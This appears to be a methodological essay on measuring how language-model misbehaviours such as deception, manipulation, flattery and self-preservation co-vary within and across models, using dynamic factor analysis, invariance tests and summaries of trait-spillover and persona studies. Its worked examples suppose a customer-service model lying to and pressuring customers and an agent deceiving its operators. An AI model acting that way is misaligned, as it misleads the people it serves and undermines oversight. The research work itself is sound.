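| | Deception now | Manipulation now | Deception one step earlier | Manipulation one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception now | 1 | 0.56 | 0.384 | 0.336 |
| Manipulation now | 0.56 | 1 | 0.336 | 0.294 |

The covariance of deception and manipulation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 when both are measured at the same time. When they are measured one step apart, it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, whichever behaviour comes first. The second covariance is 0.6 times the first because the factor's autoregression is 0.6.

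If there is only one factor and the unique parts of different behaviours are uncorrelated at every lag, the loadings cancel in this ratio, so it must be the same for every pair of behaviours. If flattery has a loading of 0.6, its covariance with deception is 0.48 at lag 0 and 0.288 at lag 1, so the ratio is again 0.6. At lag 2 every ratio should be 0.36. The test does not work for a behaviour paired with itself, because its variance at lag 0 includes the unique part. For deception, the lag 1 ratio is 0.384.

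Different ratios would indicate a second factor with its own rate of decay, a delayed effect on some of the behaviours, or a direct effect of one behaviour on another. But estimated ratios also vary by chance. With 100 steps, the ratio for deception and manipulation has a standard error of about 0.16, so a ratio of 0.4 for a second pair would be weak evidence against a single factor. With 1,000 steps, the standard error is about 0.05.

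Delays can also make a factor undetectable with P-technique. Suppose the factor has no carry-over, deception responds to it at once with a loading of 0.8, and manipulation responds one step later with a loading of 0.7. The same-time covariance is then zero, so the two behaviours would look unrelated in P-technique. But manipulation has a covariance of 0.56 with deception one step earlier.

The same covariance of 0.56 could come from a direct effect. The model may pressure the customer in its next message because its earlier lie is now part of the conversation, without a shared factor causing both. A third behaviour can help separate these explanations. Suppose flattery also responds to the factor at once, with a loading of 0.6. If manipulation is a delayed response to the factor, its covariance with flattery one step earlier is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If manipulation is a reaction to the lie itself,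 the covariance is only 0.56 × 0.48 = 0.27, because flattery is related to manipulation only through deception.

With a language model, a researcher can also check this more directly by replacing the lie in the transcript with a truthful message and letting the model continue from there. If the model then manipulates the customer less, the earlier message itself affects the later one, which a correlation over time cannot establish.

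### Estimating the models

One way to estimate these models is to treat the same behaviour at different lags as separate variables and factor-analyze them together. The table above is the top half of the matrix for two behaviours and two successive steps. The bottom half repeats these covariances, since the relations within the earlier step are the same as those within the later one. This is called a block-Toeplitz matrix, and standard software for structural equation models can fit these models to it.

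The repetition causes problems for tests of fit. *Psychometric network models from time-series and panel data* warns that copying the data can give a false number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of independent facts left over to test the model. In one of Molenaar's examples, with 50 simulated occasions, the usual test accepted a model of the same form as the one that had generated the data when the matrix covered two successive steps, but rejected it when the matrix covered four. He therefore compared rival models on the same matrix, which is safer than relying on a single test.

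The other main method is to write the model in state-space form, with one equation for how the hidden factor changes and another for how it produces the observed scores. The Kalman filter then estimates the factor one step at a time, predicting its next value and then correcting the prediction with the new scores.

In the example with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, suppose that deception is 1.5 standard deviations above its average in the first message and manipulation is 1 above. The calculation goes as follows:

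1. Before seeing any scores, the filter assumes that the factor is 0, with a variance of 1.
2. The first message's scores raise the estimate to 1.26 and reduce its variance to 0.27. Deception counts for more than manipulation because it has less unique variance.
3. The prediction for the next message is 0.6 × 1.26 = 0.76, with a variance of 0.74.
4. If both behaviours are exactly average in the second message, the estimate falls to 0.25.

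The second message alone would give an estimate of 0. The filter's estimate is higher because a spell of dishonesty usually takes a few messages to fade. A computer estimates the loadings and the autoregression by searching for the values that make the observed scores most probable given the filter's predictions.

### Which data from language models form a series

Researchers have developed dynamic factor analysis mainly for psychological, physiological and economic data. Whether it suits a language model depends on whether anything carries over from one occasion to the next:

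| Series | What carries over | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in one conversation | the text so far | few messages |
| Steps in an agent's run | the text so far, notes, changes to files | trends and unequal steps |
| Checkpoints | the weights | strong trends |
| Separate conversations without memory | nothing | no lagged covariance to model |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a developer saves during training. A series of checkpoints can show whether deception and manipulation rise and fall together as training proceeds, and whether one changes before the other. But the individual in that analysis is a training run, so the result does not describe how the finished model varies from one conversation to the next.

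For separate conversations without memory, dynamic factor analysis gives the same answer as P-technique and adds unnecessary parameters.

Within a conversation, the carry-over may come from the customer instead of the model. An angry customer tends to stay angry for several messages, and the model may be evasive throughout because it responds to each angry message in the same way. A researcher would then find a persistent factor, although nothing persists in the model. To rule this out, the researcher can script the customer's messages and randomly vary how angry each one is. Any remaining carry-over must then come from the model or from what it has already written.

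### Trends, switches and unequal steps

A trend can look like a very persistent factor. Suppose deception and manipulation each rise by 2 points over a run of 100 steps and otherwise fluctuate independently, with a variance of 1. The trend alone produces a covariance of about 0.33 at lag 0 and 0.32 at lag 1, a ratio of 0.97. A ratio close to 1 may therefore reflect a trend rather than a persistent factor.

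Molenaar, De Gooijer and Schmitz, in *Dynamic factor analysis of nonstationary multivariate time series*, account for a trend by including a mean that changes linearly over time. With a language model, researchers can also run the same task many times and subtract the average score at each step, which removes a trend of any shape. But the trend may be an important finding. If an agent deceives its operators more and more as a task goes on, the company needs to know, whether or not the fluctuations around that trend have a factor structure.

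Both the averages of behaviours and the relations between them can change over time. Molenaar and Ram describe a state-space model in which the loadings and the autoregression can drift. They tested it on one simulated series of four variables and 100 occasions, in which the autoregression rose steadily from 0 to 0.9, and the estimate followed the rise closely. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because it used a single simulated series in which only the autoregression changed.

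Other models allow sudden switches between hidden states. *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (Faleh, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of psychotherapy patients who rated their working relationship with their therapist. Their answers reflected three factors at first, but in later sessions most patients' answers reflected only one. In another study, students who dropped out of university had changed hidden state six measurement occasions earlier, on average. A similar analysis might show that an agent's behaviour changes some steps before it commits a serious fault. However, Faleh and colleagues warn that researchers must specify the possible states in advance, because searching for them without a theory is not feasible with models this complex.

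Steps of unequal duration distort the autoregression. One step in an agent's run may be a short search and the next a long piece of writing. If the factor keeps 60 per cent of its value over one unit of time, it keeps only 36 per cent over two. In a run where half the steps last one unit and half last two, the lag-1 ratio would be about 0.48, which is too low for the short steps and too high for the long ones. *Mood-Reactive Self-Esteem and Depression Vulnerability*, a study that used smartphone ratings, adjusts for this by including the length of each gap and its interactions with the measured variables in the model. Chen and colleagues, whose model of personality ratings combines common and individual loadings, avoid the problem by making the covariance between two occasions depend directly on the time between them.

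For a language model, the analyst also has to decide whether to measure time in tokens, messages or minutes. Minutes are probably the worst choice, since the time a model takes to respond depends partly on how busy the servers are. The unit limits what the analysis can detect. Molenaar found little connection between the infant's heart rate and breathing, and suggested that three-minute intervals were too long to detect it, because researchers who study that connection usually measure about every quarter of a second. Likewise, one score per message cannot show the order of events within a message.

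### Event logs

An agent's log usually records which actions occurred and when, such as searching the manual, asking a supervisor or issuing a refund. Most actions are absent at most steps, so scoring each one as 0 or 1 and computing covariances would give unstable results. Chen, Ling and Ying (2025), in *A Dynamic Factor Model for Multivariate Counting Process Data*, model the rate at which each type of event occurs instead. They developed the model for logs of adults solving problems on a computer. With one factor and one past action, the rate of event j at time t is

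rateⱼ(t) = exp[βⱼ₀ + βⱼX(t) + aⱼθX(t)]

Here βⱼ₀ sets the baseline rate, and X(t) records whether the past action has occurred. The coefficient βⱼ is the average effect of that action on the later rate, θ is the factor, and aⱼ is the loading. Suppose X(t) is 1 once the agent has issued an unauthorised refund, βⱼ is 0.7 and aⱼ is 0.5. After a first unauthorised refund, the rate of further ones doubles in an average run, where θ is 0. The rate becomes 3.3 times as high where θ is 1, and 1.2 times as high where θ is −1.

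This model uses the actual times of the events, so it can handle unequal steps. Unlike the two dynamic factor models, it also estimates the effect of past actions separately from the factor. But θ stays constant for each subject, and the estimates rely on many independent subjects. If each subject is one run of the company's model, θ describes how runs differ but can't describe a disposition that rises and falls during a run.

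### How long a series has to be

There is little firm evidence on how long a series must be. *Forecasting Intra-individual Changes of Affective States Taking into Account Inter-individual Differences* notes that we know little about how dynamic models with hidden variables perform in samples of limited size. According to Faleh and colleagues, data sets of this kind typically contain from thirty to several hundred time points, but this common practice does not show that thirty is enough. In Molenaar's simulated example, 50 occasions of four variables were enough to identify the correct maximum lag and to estimate the loadings fairly closely. However, this was one series, and he considered only single-factor models.

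Tomašević, Golino and Christensen (2026), in *A Latent Oscillator Measurement Model to Simulate Emotional-Expression Score Dynamics in Video*, provide more systematic evidence, though not on dynamic factor models themselves. They simulated data in which two or three hidden processes each affected four variables, with 50 or 100 series in every data set. They then tested four methods that build a network of the variables and group those with strong connections. The percentages show how often each method found the right number of processes, over 21,600 data sets at each length:

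| Method | What it analyses | 100 time points | 25 time points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynEGA | changes in the variables | 93.9 | 86.3 |
| Static EGA | levels, ignoring their order | 88.4 | 91.3 |
| GraphicalVAR | what remains after modelling carry-over | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| GIMME | the same, with each series fitted separately | 17.6 | 0 |

The method that ignores order came second with 100 time points and first with 25. An analyst who only wants to know which behaviours belong together may therefore gain little from modelling time, even when the occasions are not independent. This result depends partly on how the simulated series start. In one set of conditions with 100 time points, the success rate fell from 91 to 53 per cent for static EGA and from 99 to 84 per cent for DynEGA when the series started from different states instead of a common one.

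GIMME was the only method that fitted each series separately, as an analyst with a single run would have to do. With 25 time points, every attempt ended in an error, and with 100, about two thirds ran out of time. This does not show that 100 time points are too few to study one series, because Tomašević and colleagues had adapted GIMME to a task it was not designed for. The other methods succeeded with 25 points, but they used data from at least 50 series, so 25 may not be enough for a single series.

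Even when a model can be fitted, its estimates may look more precise than they are, because the usual formulas for standard errors assume independent data. In *Analytic Standard Errors for Exploratory Process Factor Analysis*, Zhang, Browne and colleagues derive standard errors that allow for the dependence between successive occasions.

The company can make up for the shortage of data by running its model many times. All the runs come from the same weights and system prompt, so combining them does not mix different individuals. Fifty runs of 25 steps would give 1,200 pairs of successive steps. The factor's average level may still differ between runs, because some tasks are more tempting than others. If half the factor's variance is constant within a run and the other half has an autoregression of 0.6, the lag-1 ratio is 0.8, and the ratio levels off at 0.5 at long lags instead of falling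 to zero.

Subtracting each run's own average removes these differences but introduces another error, because an average over only 25 steps includes some of the slow fluctuation, which is then subtracted too. A true ratio of 0.6 would then be estimated as roughly 0.5. A few long runs are therefore better than many short ones for estimating how long a spell of bad behaviour lasts.

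## Testing whether the same factors hold between and within models

If a researcher factor-analyses a hundred models and also runs a separate P-technique analysis on some of them, whether the results agree depends on what counts as the same factor. Psychologists faced this problem when comparing groups of people, such as speakers of two languages who answer the same questionnaire, and they distinguish several grades of sameness. These grades apply equally well to comparisons between two language models, or between the between-model and within-model levels.

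### Grades of sameness

Defining the grades requires an intercept, which the earlier equations left out because it doesn't affect covariances within a model. For behaviour j of model i,

xᵢⱼ = τᵢⱼ + λᵢⱼF + uᵢⱼ

where τᵢⱼ is the intercept, the model's average score on occasions when the factor is zero. Each grade below includes the ones above it.

| Grade | What is equal | What an analyst can then compare |
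|---|---|---|
| Same number of factors | the number of columns in Λ | how many dispositions each model needs |
| Same pattern (configural invariance) | which behaviours load on which factor | which behaviours go together |
| Equal loadings (weak or metric invariance) | the size of each loading | how much the factors vary and correlate |
| Equal intercepts (strong or scalar invariance) | the average score at a given level of the factor | which model is higher on the factor |

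*Reconsidering Cluster Bias in Multilevel Data* describes a further form, strict invariance, which also requires equal unique variances, and cites the view that this requirement is unrealistic in many applications.

Adolf and colleagues start from a more general definition by Gideon Mellenbergh. Measurement invariance holds if, given the level of the factor, the distribution of scores does not depend on which individual produced them.

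Suppose the company wants to replace its customer-service model with a newer one that has the same loadings. The old model's intercept for flattery is 1 and the new model's is 3, because its developer trained it to sound warm. When both models are equally dishonest, the new one flatters more, so a company that judged dishonesty by flattery would reject it unfairly. But flattery rises by the same amount in both models when the factor rises, so a monitor that looks for unusual flattery could work for either. So equal loadings matter more than equal intercepts for applying a between-model pattern to one model's fluctuations.

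### Invariance without ergodicity

Measurement invariance is a weaker condition than ergodicity. Adolf and colleagues separate the measurement part of a model, which connects the scores to the factors, from the process part, which describes how the factors change over time. Ergodicity requires both parts to be the same for every individual at all times, while measurement invariance concerns only the measurement part. Two language models could have the same loadings and intercepts even if one is far more dishonest on average and its dishonest spells last ten messages while the other's last two.

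Adolf and colleagues tried this on three of the 22 students who had rated themselves for 90 days in Borkenau and Ostendorf's study. They used six items about extraversion and six about agreeableness, and compared the students in pairs. The table shows the BIC, an index that falls with better fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower values are better.

| Students | Same pattern only | Equal loadings | Equal loadings and intercepts |
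|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 13 | 2942 | 2913 | 3044 |
| 7 and 22 | 2616 | 2583 | 2757 |
| 13 and 22 | 3053 | 3025 | 3066 |

Equal loadings gave the best result for every pair, and equal intercepts gave the worst. But the students' factors behaved differently over time. Student 7's agreeableness carried over from one day to the next, student 13's factors did not carry over, and student 22's factors affected each other for two days.

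This is modest evidence that people share loadings. Adolf and colleagues chose students whose ratings were roughly normally distributed and had no obvious trends, and they assumed the same two-factor pattern for everyone. Equal loadings scored better on AIC, which penalizes extra parameters less, but by only 3 to 7 points. They also point out that equal loadings within three people do not show that the same factors explain the differences between people.

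Their method can also reveal some changes within one individual. On bad-tempered days, student 7's answers to some agreeableness items seemed to shift by more than the factor could explain, although including this effect did not improve the BIC. An analyst could likewise check whether a customer's anger affects a language model's flattery directly or only through the factor.

### Setting the loadings equal across levels

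Two-level factor analysis estimates the between-model and within-model factors from one table of scores, in which each language model is measured on many occasions. It splits the scores into each model's average and the deviations from that average, then fits a factor model to the covariances of each part. The analyst runs it once with separate loadings at each level and once with the same loadings at both. If the version with the same loadings fits much worse, the loadings differ between the levels.

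The same method can test whether intercepts are equal across models. If all models have the same loadings and intercepts, their averages for a behaviour can differ only because their average levels of the factor differ. *Testing strong factorial invariance using three-level structural equation modeling* explains that the between-model unique variances are then zero. With a single factor, this implies that the models' true averages for any two behaviours correlate perfectly. The behaviours in Petrova and Burden's comparison of 24 models correlated at 0.54 on average. If a single factor lay behind them, the models' intercepts would have to differ, unless measurement error in the averages fully explains why the correlations are not perfect.

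According to *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability*, if all groups have equal loadings, the loadings are also equal across levels. This holds only if the differences in intercepts are unrelated to one another and to the factor, which factor models normally assume about unique parts. That assumption is doubtful for language models. Suppose deception, manipulation and flattery have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 within every model. Some developers train against both deception and flattery, others train against neither, and none trains against manipulation. Deception and flattery will then be correlated across models, and manipulation will be unrelated to both, even though all three behaviours share a factor within every model.

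The reverse inference also fails, because the between-model and within-model loadings can be equal even when individual models' loadings differ. The within-model part of the analysis averages over models. The results of Schmiedek and colleagues' cognitive tests were close to this case.

A diary study of burnout, *Within- and between-person factor structure of the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory*, applied the two-level test to people. Setting the loadings equal across levels made the two-factor model fit significantly worse (the chi-square rose by about 51 for 8 degrees of freedom). The practical difference was smaller than this suggests, since the CFI, a fit index with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.936 to 0.926 and the BIC hardly changed. However, an index of misfit at the between-person level more than doubled, from 0.058 to 0.132. Requiring equal intercepts as well reduced the CFI to 0.858.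 As in the study of the three students, the loadings were much closer to equal than the intercepts.

### How congruence can mislead

An analyst can also estimate each set of loadings separately, then compare the sets with Tucker's congruence coefficient. This method needs no joint model, so it works when one set comes from a comparison of models and the other from a P-technique study of a single model. The usual cut-offs are 0.85 for good similarity and 0.95 for practically identical factors.

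These cut-offs are far too easy to reach when all the loadings are positive. Suppose deception, manipulation and flattery have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 between models, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 within one model. The order is reversed, but the coefficient is

φ = (0.48 + 0.49 + 0.48) / 1.49 = 0.97

No arrangement of these three numbers gives a lower value. An ordinary correlation between the two sets would be −1. A general factor like Petrova and Burden's, where almost every loading is positive, would probably show high congruence with any general factor found within a model, so the coefficient would be little help in judging whether the two were the same.

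*Plausible but Not Valid* recommends a comparison with shuffled data, which can reveal this problem. In that study, 37 models answered questionnaires in the role of real employees, and the researchers compared each model's factors with those of the human sample, before and after shuffling the item labels. For the work performance questionnaire, average congruence was 0.83 and fell to 0.37 after shuffling. For the work engagement questionnaire, it was 0.86 and fell only to 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance.

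Factors with high congruence can also fit the data poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the five factors had similar loadings in two halves of the runs, with a congruence of at least 0.957, but the factor model's CFI was only 0.646 because it left many of the correlations unexplained.

### The idiographic filter

Equal loadings may be too strict a requirement. As described earlier, Nesselroade and Molenaar proposed letting loadings differ between individuals. Their method, the idiographic filter, requires only that the correlations between the factors be the same for everyone.

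Nesselroade and Molenaar illustrate the method with five pregnant women who rated their moods every day for more than 100 days. A model that held the factor correlations equal across the women and let the loadings vary fitted better than one that did the reverse. Because the factor correlations were the same for all five women, a second factor analysis of those correlations gave factors that all five shared, which they interpret as activity and affect. The original loadings were also fairly similar across the women.

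If all the loadings are free, the filter is easy to satisfy, because the analyst can rotate each individual's factors until the correlations between them match everyone else's, without changing the fit. Matching correlations are informative only if enough loadings are fixed in advance, for example by assuming that overreach does not depend on a dishonesty factor. With a single factor there are no correlations to compare, so the filter cannot test whether a general alignment factor is the same in two models.

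### GIMME

GIMME (group iterative multiple model estimation), which Kathleen Gates and Molenaar developed for brain imaging, looks for relations over time that most individuals share. It works as follows:

1. Fit a separate time-series model to each individual, with only the carry-over of each variable.
2. For each possible additional path, such as one from deception at one step to manipulation at the next, count the individuals whose model it would significantly improve.
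3. Add the path to everyone's model if it would help a large majority, commonly 75 per cent, and repeat until no such path remains.
4. Add further paths for single individuals until each model fits.

GIMME estimates separate coefficients for each model, so a shared path can be strong in one model and weak or even reversed in another. It can therefore establish something close to a shared pattern, but not equal loadings. Its basic form describes effects among the measured behaviours and includes no factors. Like dynamic factor analysis, GIMME suits messages in a conversation or steps in an agent's run better than separate conversations.

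The methods need different amounts of data. These figures are rough guides based on the studies above and on the size of sampling errors:

| Method | Models | Occasions per model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing loadings between models | two or more | 100 or more, preferably 300 |
| Two-level factor analysis | about 100 | dozens |
| Congruence between levels | about 100 for one set of loadings, one for the other | 300 for the single model |
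| Idiographic filter | five or more, with at least two factors | 100 or more |
| GIMME | ten or more | 100 or more steps in order |

Adding conversations cannot make up for a shortage of models. With 100 independent models, a between-model correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.09, about half what it would be with 24 models.

### Variants of three base models

The nearest existing evidence comes from Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They deliberately raised one trait at a time in a language model and measured what happened to the others. They used three base models: Qwen3.5-9B, its pre-trained version Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. For each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, they produced variants in up to four ways:

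- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward

For seven traits, they also fine-tuned variants to lower the trait. GPT-5.6-luna then scored every variant on every trait, using at least 100 test questions per trait. Hunter and colleagues call the change in an untargeted trait "spillover". They transform the scores to stretch differences near the ends of the scale, then measure spillover in standard deviations of the trait's scores on single questions. They excluded 24 of the 240 attempts to raise a trait because the targeted trait hardly changed.

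For the factor analysis, they selected 19 traits that correspond to ideas from human psychology and treated the variants of each base model as a population, with 73 to 89 rows. They subtracted each method's average spillover, so that general differences between, say, prompting and fine-tuning could not produce a factor. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance:

| Factor | Highest average loadings |
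|---|---|
| 1 | narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81 |
| 2 | agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68 |
| 3 | honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

Each base model's factors had a congruence of at least 0.92 with the consensus of the other two, while 95 per cent of shuffled data sets gave less than 0.58. The agreement is therefore stronger than positive loadings alone would produce. Parallel analysis supported three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but only one or two when the data were limited to fine-tuned variants that had a trait raised. The lower count is partly due to having only 14 to 18 rows per model, because random data of that size produce a first eigenvalue about twice as large as random data with 80 rows.

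### Why the variants are neither individuals nor occasions in the usual sense

This analysis resembles R-technique because each row is a variant represented by its averages. But R-technique normally compares individuals whose differences were not created by an experimenter, while these variants differ because the experimenters changed one trait at a time. The analysis also resembles P-technique because the rows share a base model, but many rows have different weights, and none is a single conversation. Each trait has its own test questions, so no conversation is scored on more than one trait.

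The correlations depend on which interventions the experimenters choose. Suppose there are 80 variants of a base model. One raises deception by 1 unit and manipulation by 0.27, another raises manipulation by 1 and deception by 0.27, and the other 78 change neither. (Hunter and colleagues found that untargeted traits typically moved about 0.27 times as much as the targeted one.) The two behaviours correlate at 0.49. If the experimenters replace five of the 78 with variants whose prompts ask for dishonesty of every kind and raise both behaviours by 1, the correlation rises to 0.90, even though the base model is the same.

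The three base models agree partly because the researchers used the same prompts, examples and judge for all of them. Any example of cooperation also shows other traits, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot clearly separate the properties of a model from those of the training data. The Qwen models also share the same pre-training, so the three base models are not independent.

### What the factors miss about training

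Hunter and colleagues found that when a trait is raised, the side effects on other traits depend considerably on the method. If one fixed structure linked the traits inside a model, the side effects would be similar whatever the method. The side effects of fine-tuning correlated at 0.58 with those of system prompts, but only at 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the side effects of fine-tuning varied less between base models than between methods, with a correlation of 0.71 between one base model and the others.

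Side effects can also be much larger in one direction than the other. Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. A correlation has no direction, so a factor model cannot represent this difference.

Some of the most worrying effects do not appear in the three factors. Fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on average across the three base models, and lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. Compliance with harmful requests was not among the 19 traits in the factor analysis, because the researchers classed it as safety behaviour instead of personality. A developer who saw only that cooperation is grouped with honesty would have no warning. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, yet self-preservation had no average loading larger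 than 0.07 on any factor. These loadings are averaged over the three base models, so loadings with opposite signs may have cancelled out.

The researchers also looked for behavioural factors in activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They used an earlier version of the experiment, which had 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base. All 24 kinds of training moved the activations in partly the same direction. After the researchers removed this shared movement, traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs, and only one of that version's six behavioural factors appeared in the activations. The researchers have not tested the current version's three factors this way.

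### One model playing many characters

Giving one model many personas also produces many rows without changing the weights. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, each model received facts about 100 real employees, such as age, education and job. It then answered 68 items as each employee, with all the items in a single request. Every row therefore has a score for every item, as P-technique requires.

As with the simulated students described earlier, these factors describe how a model portrays people, not how its own behaviour varies. The portrayals were also too uniform. On average, 67 per cent of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire were too similar to count as distinct, compared with 33 per cent among the real employees. The general factor was also stronger than in people on all four questionnaires. The researchers suggest that a model may reduce a persona to a single trait, say "hardworking",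 and answer different kinds of items on that basis, so a general factor among personas could be a sign that the model is caricaturing people.

The share of variance that personas explain also differs widely between studies. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in scores, and the choice of model for 0.3 to 2.6 per cent. Agreement between models is unsurprising in that case, since the instructions produce most of the variation. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) examined features of the language that models use in character. Differences between personas accounted for 17 to 51 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, and the rest was variation between samples of the same persona.

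In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied personas using model activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and ran a separate principal component analysis on each model, with roles as the rows.

The three models had the broadest dimension in common, but the narrower ones differed increasingly between them. The first component runs from fantastical characters to roles close to the default assistant, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between models. The second component correlated at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but at less than 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and Gemma's component was almost unrelated to theirs.

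Unlike most persona studies, the one by Lu and colleagues also observed ordinary conversations. They defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the default assistant's activations and the average activations across roles. Models moved away from the assistant end when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on itself, and this movement predicted harmful or bizarre responses. Keeping the activations within a normal range made such responses less frequent. So a dimension found by comparing roles also varied from turn to turn within a single model, and changing it affected behaviour. This is good evidence that some structure carries over from one kind of variation to another, though both kinds occurred in the same weights. It doesn't show whether deception and manipulation vary together, or whether a factor found across different developers' models would also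 hold within one model.

### A design that estimates both levels

A direct test needs many models placed in the same situations, with a judge scoring the same full set of behaviours in every conversation. The 25-model questionnaire study is nearly large enough, with 30 runs per model, and its data are public. But it used a fresh conversation for each item, so its data are unsuitable for P-technique.

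A suitable study could use 100 models, 300 situations with two runs each, and eight behaviours. That makes 60,000 conversations, less than three times as many as Petrova and Burden's 24 models and 904 scenarios produced. The situations would follow the rules for P-technique described earlier, with scripts of fixed length, separate judges for the behaviours, and temptations of randomly varied strength. For each behaviour,

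score = overall mean + model effect + situation effect + model-by-situation effect + run effect

Each effect has its own covariances among the eight behaviours:

| Effect | What its covariances show |
|---|---|
| Model | the between-model structure |
| Situation | which behaviours the same situations bring out in all models |
| Model by situation | which behaviours go together in a model's own peculiar reactions |
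| Run | which behaviours go together through chance events in a conversation |

The last three add up to the average within-model structure. Suppose deception and manipulation have a within-model covariance of 0.56, of which situations account for 0.30, reactions specific to individual models for 0.12 and chance events for 0.14. More than half of the covariance then comes from situations that affect all models alike.

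An ordinary two-level analysis would treat the 30,000 combinations of model and situation as if each model had its own independent situations. Here the models share the same 300 situations, which limits how precisely the situation effect can be estimated. *Impact of Not Addressing Partially Cross-Classified Multilevel Structure in Testing Measurement Invariance* uses simulations to study how ignoring a related kind of overlap affects tests of invariance.

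The analysis could then proceed in five steps:

1. Factor-analyse each model separately, using half of the situations, and repeat the analysis with the other half.
2. Compare the loadings of different models. If two halves of one model's data have a congruence of 0.90, two different models can hardly be expected to agree better than that.
3. Estimate the between-model factors from the model effects, after removing the error that comes from using a limited number of situations.
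4. Test whether setting the loadings equal between models, and then across levels, makes the fit worse.
5. Predict manipulation in new situations from the other behaviours, using weights from the model itself, from the average within-model structure and from the between-model structure.

The last step is the most useful for the company because a statistically significant difference in loadings may have little effect on predictions. It also avoids a weakness in Schmiedek and colleagues' version of this test, which estimated and evaluated the personal weights using data from the same days.

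The choice of models matters as much as their number, because models from the same developer can be similar. If the 100 models came from 20 developers with five models each, and differences between developers accounted for half of the variance in each behaviour, they would give about as much information on a weak correlation as 50 independent models. The researchers should also repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time. When the 25-model questionnaire study left out OpenAI's four models, the congruence of its verbosity factor fell to 0.61, although it stayed high for the other factors.

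Once such a study existed, the company could run its own model, with its own system prompt and tools, through the same 300 situations twice. It could use those 600 conversations to check whether the model's loadings fall within the range of the other models' loadings, and whether the between-model weights predict the model's behaviour better than the model's own average does.

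## What a factor across models says about one model's goals

Until someone runs a study like this, the company with the customer-service model has little more than a factor found by comparing many other models. What it can infer from that factor depends on the question it asks. Four kinds of inference are easy to confuse:

| Inference | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Relative standing | the model manipulates less than most models | other models' scores on both behaviours |
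| Covariation | it manipulates more in the conversations where it deceives more | many conversations with this model |
| Effect of training | training it not to deceive will also reduce its manipulation | training experiments |
| Goal | it has a goal that explains both behaviours | tests of how its behaviour changes when the goal calls for something different |

### Relative standing

Suppose the company has tested its model for deception but not for manipulation. Across models, deception loads at 0.8 on a common factor and manipulation at 0.7, so they correlate at 0.56. If the model is 1.5 standard deviations below average on deception, the best linear prediction for manipulation is 0.84 standard deviations below average. Deception explains 0.56², or 31 per cent, of the variance in manipulation, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.56²) = 0.83. If the scores are normally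 distributed, the chance that this model manipulates more than the average model is about 16 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before the test.

The company's prediction doesn't require a factor within any model. Suppose each model has two biased coins, and before every conversation one toss determines whether it deceives and the other whether it manipulates. The two behaviours are then independent within each model. But if the models with a low chance of deceiving also tend to have a low chance of manipulating, the prediction works just as well.

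Testing more behaviours would improve the prediction only up to a point. Even if the company knew its model's exact position on the factor, the error would have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71, because the factor explains only about half of the variance in manipulation. In Petrova and Burden's comparison of 24 models, the correlations between pairs of behaviours ranged from −0.26 to 0.94, with a median of 0.60. At the median correlation, the error in predicting one behaviour from another has a standard deviation of 0.80.

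Petrova and Burden suggest using a model's general score to predict behaviours it hasn't been tested for. This is reasonable if researchers have tested the behaviour in other models, because they can estimate its loading from those results. If no one has tested the behaviour in any model, its loading is unknown and could be close to zero, as it was for self-preservation.

Fine-tuning the model on the company's own sales conversations could also take it outside the population of models used to estimate the loadings. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning.

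The company cannot conclude from the 31 per cent figure that dishonesty lies behind 31 per cent of its model's manipulative conversations. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden give a similar example, in which school grades predict 30 per cent of the variation in students' success at college. It does not follow that 30 per cent of the exams a particular student passed were predictable from her grades.

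### When a difference between models also works within one

The company's staff can't use the correlation of 0.56 to decide which conversations to check for manipulation, since it is compatible with the two independent coins. Without a P-technique study of their own model, they need a good reason to think the factor works the same way within models as between them.

Borsboom and colleagues use height to show what such a reason would look like. It makes sense to say that Einstein could have reached a higher shelf if he had been taller. We can define height without comparing people, and we know how to change it, for example with platform shoes. Einstein in platform shoes can reach whatever a taller person can, so the same dimension describes both a change in one person and a difference between two people.

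Borsboom and colleagues argue that when intelligence is defined by a factor analysis of many people, the sentence "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower on the test" compares Einstein with someone less intelligent, although it sounds like a statement about how his mind works. They describe him answering a test item that asks for the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, holds them in memory, tries out some rules and recognises the Fibonacci series. General intelligence is not a step in this account. Even a thousand successful replications of the factor across people would not show that it plays a causal part in Einstein's answers.

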